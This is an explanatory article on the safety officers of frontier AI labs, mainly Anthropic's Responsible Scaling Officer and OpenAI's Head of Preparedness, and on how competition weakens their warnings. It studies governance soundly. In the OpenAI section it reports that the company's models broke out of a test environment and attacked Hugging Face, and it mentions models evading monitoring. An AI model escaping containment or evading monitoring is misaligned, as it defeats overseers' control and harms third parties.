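# The safety officer in a frontier AI lab, and why warnings are ignored under competitive pressure

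## What a safety officer does in an AI lab

A safety officer in an AI company is the person or office that judges whether a model is safe enough to train further or to release. The job exists mainly at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its title varies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has a Head of Preparedness. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names no officer and leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function". At other companies, a committee or an executive who also runs research does the job.

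The safety officer's job differs from safety research, though outsiders easily confuse the two. A safety researcher looks for ways to make models safer, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, and a technique that halves the failure rate is a good result. The safety officer has to judge whether a particular model is safe enough by a particular date, and half the old failure rate may still be too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides standard risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Researchers work mostly on mitigation, while the officer's judgment is part of evaluation, in which an organisation compares a risk with criteria it set beforehand. One person can do both jobs, but would then be judging whether their own safety measures are good enough.

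The criteria come from the lab's frontier safety policy, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The idea dates from 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Each company writes its own policy and can rewrite it, as several have since done, although European and Californian rules now require some of the contents.

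### From test to launch

Suppose a lab with a threshold for biological weapons has just finished training a model. Under OpenAI's threshold, which METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

Testers first have to find out what the model can do. Questioning the finished product isn't enough, because a model that has learned to refuse looks incapable even though anyone who gets around the refusals can use the ability. According to METR, serious testing therefore means removing the refusals, adding tools and searching for the prompts that produce the model's best performance, a process known as elicitation. Google also sets alert thresholds somewhat below its critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level between two rounds of tests.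 Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), testers screen models with general benchmarks during and after initial training, after later refinement and again before release, and they investigate further only where a model performs at the frontier.

At this step a well-placed officer decides which tests the model must undergo and what result counts as crossing the threshold. The developers control nearly everything else. They choose which saved version of the model to hand over, and usually control the computing time and the launch date. The date matters because testing may be rushed to meet it. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a rushed test errs towards making the model look safer than it is.

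The next step is a written report. Microsoft's testers must record their assumptions, method and results, along with any doubts about whether the test was valid. If a model has reached a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, an argument, which others can check, that the severe risks are now acceptably low. Much of the evidence for this argument (refusal rates, attempts to break the safeguards) comes from the people who built the safeguards, so the officer can send back a thin report but can't easily write a better one alone. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) commits the company to publishing reports that include the reasons for its deployment decisions, so outsiders will have some chance to compare the argument with the outcome.

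The officer is more fully responsible for the recommendation than for any other step. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. The 2025 text of Microsoft's policy also required the recommendation to include an argument that the model's marginal benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This is a strange requirement for a safety reviewer, who has no special knowledge of the benefits and will hear about them from the people who want to launch.

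Someone other than the safety officer usually decides whether to release, delay or cancel a model. According to METR's comparison, Amazon gives this decision to senior leadership, and the South Korean company Naver gives it to the board or its risk committee. At Cohere, a Canadian lab, the chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. Most of these people are also responsible for revenue or research progress. The decision may also come late. Google requires its protections against misuse to pass review before external release, but not before further development or internal use. An officer who speaks only at that review therefore has no say over the training that produced a dangerous ability.

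An officer who loses the argument may want to appeal, but companies have published little about how to do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a board committee oversight of the leadership's decisions. G42, an Emirati company, has a governance board that passes serious breaches of policy to its executive committee. Several labs let staff report concerns, some of them anonymously. But these channels mostly exist for breaches of the policy or faults in carrying it out, and an executive who weighs a warning and launches anyway may not have broken the policy. Even if the officer appeals, the board can decline to listen, and it often knows only what the executives have told it.

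The safety officer's work continues after release. Google revises its risk assessments after incidents and sends material changes to a safety case back for review. Meta monitors live traffic with automated systems. Microsoft repeats its screening at least every six months because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. The officer can still reopen the release decision, but the product team runs the service and would have to restrict it. By then customers may have built products on the model, which makes withdrawing it much more painful than delaying its release would have been.

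### How much authority, and what it rests on

The weakest form of authority is the right to be informed. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to appoint a staff member who would report to the board each quarter on test scores and on progress with the policy. The passage that METR quotes does not mention a power to recommend a delay.

Advisory power is the right to recommend while someone else decides. Its strength depends almost entirely on how hard it is to reject the advice. If the chief executive must reject it in writing, and the board sees both the advice and the rejection, advisory power can come close to a veto. A warning that someone gives in a meeting and nobody records is much easier to dismiss.

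A veto is the right to stop a training run or a launch unless a higher body overrules it. The default outcome when reviewers give no answer matters as much as the power to stop a launch. Google's rule holds a release until reviewers have found the remaining risk acceptable, so it can't go ahead without their approval. Where an officer may only object, the launch proceeds unless they do, and a late report helps whoever wants to ship. Some policies are too vague to classify. Nvidia describes risk teams with the "authority and expertise to intervene" in launch decisions, but doesn't specify whether they can stop a launch.

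Escalation means taking a warning past the person who rejected it. A safety officer can take it as high as the board, or outside the company to a regulator or the public. Going outside can't stop a launch, but an executive who is about to ignore a warning has to consider that the officer might do it. Going outside also puts the officer's career at risk, even in places like California, where the law forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

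An officer can formally hold any of these powers and still be unable to use them. Much depends on who the officer answers to and who sets their pay, budget and tenure. An officer who reports to the head of product has to tell their own boss to miss a target. The officer also needs money and computing power. Microsoft wants elicitation to match the resources of plausible attackers, which takes chips and engineers that the training team also wants. Finally, the officer needs access to the results themselves, because a summary leaves out whatever its author thought unimportant.

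Secure tenure gets the least attention. Some of the accountability passages METR collected protect employees who raise concerns, and Microsoft's passage promised them protection from retaliation. None of the passages gives the person who judges the model a fixed term or makes it harder to dismiss them after an unwelcome recommendation.

### Inside or outside the development team

An officer who works inside the development team hears of problems early, when plans are still easy to change. Engineers mention an odd result at lunch weeks before anyone writes it down. But these conversations are voluntary, and colleagues can stop having them with an officer who objects too often. An officer who shares the team's deadlines may also gradually come to share its view of them. An officer outside the team has less to lose by objecting but hears of problems much later, perhaps after the company has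 announced a date, when plans are much harder to change.

Many banks and other large companies use a scheme called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run the business and own its risks. The second line helps them manage those risks, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, independently of management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this scheme to an AI company. Research leads and product managers would own the risks of their models, and an executive such as the chief technology officer would be ultimately responsible. The second line would include lawyers, compliance staff and a chief risk officer, who would lead the monitoring and report to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. Internal auditors would inform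 the part-time directors, who otherwise depend on the executives for information.

The safety officer fits most naturally into the second line. Schuett argues that companies should generally not give this work to their existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, since such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This advice supports keeping the officer apart from the researchers. An officer with a veto fits the second line less well. Schuett places a legal team there only if it has no decision-making power, and by that test an officer who can stop a launch partly owns the risk. The veto may still be worthwhile, but it makes the auditors more important, because somebody then has to check the officer too.

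The scheme has weaknesses. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, who studied it in finance and argue that risk managers sit too close to the people who seek profits, take on their attitudes, and often lack the skill to challenge them. Another critic, Zhivitskaya, observed that risk managers may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. Auditors are more independent but often arrive too late. Spreading the work over three groups doesn't remove this trade-off between early knowledge and independence, but it gives a company some of each if the groups share information.

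Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme helps organisations meet their aims on risk, although 75% of respondents to a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries said their organisation followed it. The nearest evidence concerns audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perception. Schuett also found no sign in 2022 that big technology companies or the smaller AI labs had adopted the whole scheme. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses practical difficulties that banks face in milder form, including how a lab can find auditors independent enough to be useful and still keep its technical secrets.

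### What competition does to the judgment

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, money, staff or influence if a rival moves first. It doesn't change the test results, but it increases what the lab expects to lose by acting on them. Suppose a lab expects to lose $50 million for every week of delay, and the safety officer thinks that two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. The delay would cost the company $100 million, so it makes financial sense only if the accident would cost the company more than $100 billion. That calculation leaves out harm to other people, which might be much of the damage. The loss from delay is also easy to see and will come this quarter, whereas nobody can point to an accident that the delay prevented. An executive who decides against waiting need not be reckless, and may sincerely believe that the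 rival is less careful and that the world is safer if the more careful company stays ahead.

Some labs also formally consider competitors' models when they judge whether a release is safe. When Google's reviewers assess the risk of misuse, they may consider whether other companies' public models have similar abilities and weaker protections, because one more release would then probably add little danger. Google doesn't include this factor in its list for models that might themselves undermine human control. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have. This reasoning is sound for any single launch, because withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere protects hardly anybody. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful company to release a model sets the standard for those that follow, and an officer who applies the rule honestly will approve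 a model they would have refused if it had come first.

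## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023, in the first version of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer makes sure that the company follows the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, partly because of what competitors might do. The new version also changed the officer's authority.

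### The duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives the officer six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
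- receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy
- deciding what the policy means and how it applies in a given case

Approval is the strongest of these powers, but the power to interpret the policy may matter as often. The policy relies on phrases such as "strong argument" and "significantly more capable", and whoever decides what they mean also decides how much the company has to do before a launch. The policy is vaguer about the officer's duty on resources, and it gives the officer no separate budget.

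Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave the officer a seventh duty, to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. Anthropic now makes that promise as a company, and also gives the board quarterly updates on all reports of breaches, substantiated or not. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices include at least one executive who isn't the officer's subordinate. A complaint about the officer reaches at least one director. The board probably hears more under this arrangement, and an officer would find it harder to bury a complaint. But the old duty also protected the officer, who could bypass the chief executive and point out that the policy required it.

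Version 2.2 let the officer, acting alone, order full testing of a model that hadn't met the usual trigger for it and limit further training of a model that fell just below a threshold. The rewrite removed both powers, along with the testing rules they belonged to. The officer can still act alone in declaring that Anthropic has cut too much from a published risk assessment for outsiders to judge it. In some cases, that declaration forces an outside review.

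### Who else decides

The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report, an assessment that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and decide on the development and launch plans that follow from it. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them, so it is unclear whether the officer has a veto or can only advise the chief executive. A veto fits the text better, since a duty to approve decisions means little without the right to refuse. But the policy doesn't protect the officer from dismissal, and nobody has to record the officer's dissent for the board.

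The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Neither the Trust nor the board normally approves a launch. Under version 2.2, the officer and the chief executive had to share their decision and the underlying report with both bodies before going ahead. Now they share these "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, which mostly covers models that customers already use.

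The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already create. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report, so either can veto the argument that one more release adds little danger. But the officer and the chief executive present the case, so they have some influence over whether the comparison with competitors counts as a major part of it.

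The Trust has less say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board can therefore weaken the policy against the Trust's advice, although the Trust can respond later by choosing different directors.

### A founder in the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. He seems to have kept the post through the rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, still listed the "CSO" among those who could block a major advance, while the policy itself lists the Responsible Scaling Officer.

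A chief science officer who is also the safety officer has a conflict of interest, because they help lead the research that produces the models and also judge whether those models are safe enough. A refusal would delay their own work and might reduce the value of their shares. Less obviously, people tend to trust methods that they and their close colleagues developed. In the three lines of defence model, which Schuett applied to AI companies, an officer with both roles would own the risk and be responsible for challenging it.

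The argument for appointing a founder is that a junior officer with the same powers on paper would be much less able to use them. A chief executive can't overlook a co-founder as easily as a compliance manager, because a co-founder's resignation would alarm staff and investors. A founder can also get computing time for an extra test and knows enough to recognise a bad test.

These advantages only help if the founder wants to object, and the conflict of interest makes that less likely. A company could instead have someone outside research decide when a warning is needed, and have a founder back that decision so that the warning is heard. Anthropic's newer channels for complaints and outside review are a small step toward this.

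### The lapses of the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of how well it had kept to the policy during its first year. Anthropic (2026) still lists the results in its public log of changes to the policy. It found four lapses:

- A round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Testers replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy without first updating the policy, which one reading of the old text required.
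- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area of risk, testers hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin in scale that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay but harder for the missing elicitation, because Anthropic was relying on its own estimate of how much the tests had missed.

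For the missing elicitation, Anthropic changed its practice and began to track such gaps systematically. For the other three lapses, it changed the policy, extending the testing interval to six months, clarifying the passage on autonomy tests, and acknowledging that it couldn't yet predict safety margins with confidence. There were decent reasons for these changes. For example, the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing the lapses. Still, an officer who both interprets a policy and proposes changes to it can resolve a breach by changing the rule, and that happened in a small way in the first year.

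### The pledge to pause, before and after version 3.0

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the original pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Under version 2.2, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to build biological weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which gave strong protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't apply these at once, the officer and the chief executive could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers. If it couldn't protect the model from theft, it would delete the weights, the numbers that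 make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until level 3 security was in place.

Even then, a footnote to the pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent measures. OpenAI has a similar clause. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

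Anthropic previously addressed competitors in a footnote to its policy, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes them central. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone. Its commitments to delay depend on where competitors stand and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

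| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell |
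| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No commitment to delay |

The policy leaves open the case in the last row, where competitive pressure is greatest. Anthropic has committed to wait if no competitor is close enough to overtake it, or if every competitor is also being careful. Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

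Anthropic now promises to explain its decisions more fully. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models make its contribution to the overall risk look small. They must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk, and disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described earlier. The reports are published on a schedule rather than with each launch, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

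Outside reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and publish their opinion of it, including any disagreements. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic only has to commission a review when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits something important. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion may come too late to affect a launch, but it could still help an officer whose doubts have met with resistance. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that in October 2026 METR questioned the method behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. An officer can use such criticism in later arguments even though it didn't change the report's conclusion.

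### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in a post published the same day. First, the risk from its models had become hard to measure. The models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies haven't settled the matter, because stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models. The research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security against state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined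 its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

These reasons rest on a collective action argument. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. So a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. In version 3.0, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

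In another post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He credited the company with announcing the change before it had to act on the old text. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, supported the rewrite, arguing that specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. Mowshowitz found little in the new version that would bind the company, which can change it at any time, and concluded that the policy rests on trust.

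Some evidence supports Karnofsky's view of goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic graded this work itself. It could also meet the goal through research, without holding back a product, so the result doesn't show what the company would do if safety required a delay.

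The collective-action argument is strongest if a pause would not change competitors' behaviour. That is uncertain, because a leading lab that stopped and published its reasons might give a government grounds to act, as Anthropic once hoped. The argument is also rather broad, since it gives any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals a reason to continue at every level of danger. But a promise that the company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and admitting in advance that it would do so at least lets outsiders plan for it.

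The dispute was still going in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the rewrite among his complaints about Anthropic's conduct, along with its spending on faster AI research. Mowshowitz recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including delaying a model called Mythos.

### The later revisions of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. On April 2 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its commitments don't cover. This creates no obligation, and Anthropic had always been free to pause. It did pause some training later that year. The current text also drops version 3.0's requirement for "separate" internal reviewers of Risk Reports and refers only to comprehensive internal feedback.

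The April 29 revision strengthened the Trust, which can now demand an outside review, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. On May 26 Anthropic redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far worse than COVID-19. The new definition requires more ability, because the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but it lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19.

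The July revision may matter most to the officer, because it changed the threshold for automated AI research, which also determines when a model counts as highly capable. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling is a demanding standard. If larger computers and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of AI by 9 in a year, progress at double the rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic clarified in July that progress at a steady or slowing rate wouldn't count, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools, because the company wants to detect a runaway acceleration. But the clarification means that AI could do a large share of the research before the commitments to delay apply.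 According to an item on Calvin's list, Claude was leading 26% of AI development tasks by October.

In July Anthropic also stopped giving the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive it, and the rest see a version with minimal cuts. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer people can now check the officer's judgment against the full evidence. In November, shortly before its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report.

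### Losing power without being overruled

Suppose a model in training reaches the capabilities that require level 3 security, and the security team needs three more months to provide it. Under version 2.2, the officer could point to a sentence that required a pause. A chief executive who wanted to continue had to break a public commitment or ask the board to change it. Under version 3.4, the officer has to argue that this risk outweighs the benefits, and the chief executive can reply that a less careful competitor is a month behind. The officer can still refuse approval, but now has to rely on their own judgment, which a colleague can dispute in good faith.

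An officer whose authority comes from enforcing a policy loses some of that authority when the policy changes, and the loss affects every later decision. Nobody had to overrule a warning for this to happen, so counting the warnings Anthropic rejected would not reveal it. The officer may even have wanted the change, since the officer and the chief executive propose amendments together.

The old text was weaker in practice than it looked, because the officer first had to establish that a model had crossed a threshold, and colleagues could reasonably disagree about that. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one such threshold, the ability to do a junior researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

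Much now depends on the attitudes of the people involved. In its advertisement for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic seeks someone who enjoys balancing the reduction of catastrophic risks against "staying on the frontier of AI development". This describes the job honestly, but it makes competitive pressure part of the safety team's own work. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Version 2.2 of the policy required more of this restraint, so the officer now depends more on developers being willing to exercise it.

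Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9, 2026, and posted his letter to colleagues online. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he wanted to study poetry. Sharma wasn't the Responsible Scaling Officer, and he didn't identify a launch he had tried to stop or a warning that anyone had rejected. The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt the pressure, but we can't tell from it whether that pressure changed a decision.

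## OpenAI's Head of Preparedness and the teams around the post

OpenAI published a trial version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The company's Head of Preparedness is the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's policy lists its officer's duties, but the second version of OpenAI's framework doesn't mention the Head of Preparedness.

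In the trial version of the framework, OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for research, testing, forecasting and regular reports to a new Safety Advisory Group. In the second version, it assigns testing to "our team" and has the advisory group oversee the framework together with "the safety organization leader". Since then, the head's authority has depended on how executives choose to organise the company, which they can change without amending a published rule.

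### From the testers to the board

OpenAI applies the framework to any release that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already covers the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, settles doubtful cases. Testers begin with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed the threshold. They send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert testers or a laboratory study. The scores don't bind the group, which weighs all the evidence together, so its decision can reflect a tester's unease about a good result or a manager's optimism about a bad one.

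If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers how the release could lead to severe harm, how well the protections work, and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The advisory group then makes its recommendation, which can include a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable when a small fix would do, but it also means the safety reviewers have to worry about disrupting the launch, which many other people at the company already worry about.

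The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. They can also decide without the group's participation, because under the framework the group can't "filibuster". A decision at OpenAI can therefore go ahead if the advisory group doesn't respond, whereas at Google the reviewers' silence would hold it up. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so an inconvenient adviser could be gone within a year without being dismissed. The leadership also chooses the group's chair and is responsible for giving the safety work enough resources.

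The group's power is therefore advisory, though its advice is harder to dismiss than an informal remark. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, lets employees ask for a summary, and promises to publish its own reasons for major releases. But it doesn't promise to tell the public when the chief executive and the group disagree.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. It dates from May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025) and became an independent board committee that September under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced then that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general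 of California and Delaware also recognised the committee's power to halt a release.

This amounts to a veto, but the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety tests, and the framework doesn't give the advisory group its own way to reach the committee. If the chief executive rejected a group member's advice, that member could use the general channel for employees' concerns or hope that the committee asked about the issue.

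If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule helps a safety officer more than any of the procedures above. It gives the officer the same kind of support as Anthropic's old pledge to pause, and it has the same weakness, because colleagues can dispute whether the model has reached the level.

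### When a competitor is less careful

The 2025 version added a clause about competitors. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area of risk, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
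- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition mostly slows the race to the bottom it is meant to prevent. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its own to 60% and still satisfy the third condition. The first condition might rule that out, because many people who couldn't get help from the competitor's model might get it from OpenAI's. So the protection comes from the first condition, which depends on OpenAI's own estimate, made under pressure from the competitor whose release started the discussion.

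The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would alert the board, regulators and other labs that the standard had fallen. But the advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges an ordinary release, much as Google's reviewers may. It can do this without anyone invoking the clause or announcing a change. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a case that rests largely on such a comparison, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule.

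### Who has held the post

Three people have headed Preparedness since 2023, and the post was vacant for months. The table includes changes in the reporting line above the post because these may have affected the officer's authority as much as changes in who held it.

| Date | Holder or reporting line |
|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, is the first head. OpenAI then moves him to research on AI reasoning. |
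| 2024 to 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela heads Preparedness, then moves to other work at OpenAI. |
| 2025 to February 2026 | The post is vacant. |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro joins from Anthropic as head. |
| March 2026 | Oversight of safety reportedly moves from Sam Altman, the chief executive, to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI folds safety into research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, leaves. At the end of the month Scandinaro's job changes. |
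| August 2026 | OpenAI identifies Saachi Jain as head of safety. The leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks report to her. |

When Altman advertised the vacancy in December 2025, he offered a salary of $555,000 plus shares and warned that the job would be stressful. The pay suggests that OpenAI took the post seriously, but a new head also needs time. Scandinaro had about five months to learn which testers to trust and which results looked too good, and to find allies before the first serious disagreement.

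The reported change in March could matter more. If safety reports to the chief research officer, its disputes with the research teams first reach an executive whose main job is to produce better models, rather than the chief executive, who is responsible for both safety and research. Chen may be willing to delay a model, and he probably understands the tests better than Altman does. But the safety staff would have to either persuade him first or go over his head.

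### The dispute of August 2026

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, pointing to research leaders for each area of risk, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

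Despite the denial, the two accounts agree that senior staff responsible for particular subjects, such as biology or cybersecurity, now do the work. They differ on whether these people still form a team. TNW reports that they sit within existing teams and that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

Who combines the separate findings matters more for a launch decision. A model's biology and cybersecurity risks might each be tolerable, but if the model is also good at evading monitoring, both findings are less reassuring. Under the 2023 arrangement, the Preparedness team combined the evidence in its reports to the advisory group. Jain can do this now, and the advisory group still exists to do it, but Jain also runs a whole safety organisation.

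OpenAI had other senior safety staff. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Her title covers two functions that could conflict. OpenAI lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

OpenAI's safety rules were changing as well. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August 18 the company was rewriting it, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, because its models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the text. The 2025 version had predicted an update before any model reached the Critical level. On September 1, with the rewrite still under way,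 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

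OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review process that starts earlier than the old one. A model must pass one review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to release. The earlier review partly addresses the risk that a dangerous model does harm before anyone considers launching it. The advisory group's role is less clear. Under the 2025 text, the group reviewed every release the framework covered, whereas the November post says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. This may be loose drafting, or it may mean that some decisions no longer go to the group, which would make the people running each review more important.

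### Computing power as authority

A safety officer can only object to dangers that someone has found, and finding them takes computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how a company can limit safety work without rejecting any of its conclusions. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It did research and had no role in approving launches, but it and the safety officer depended on the same executives for chips.

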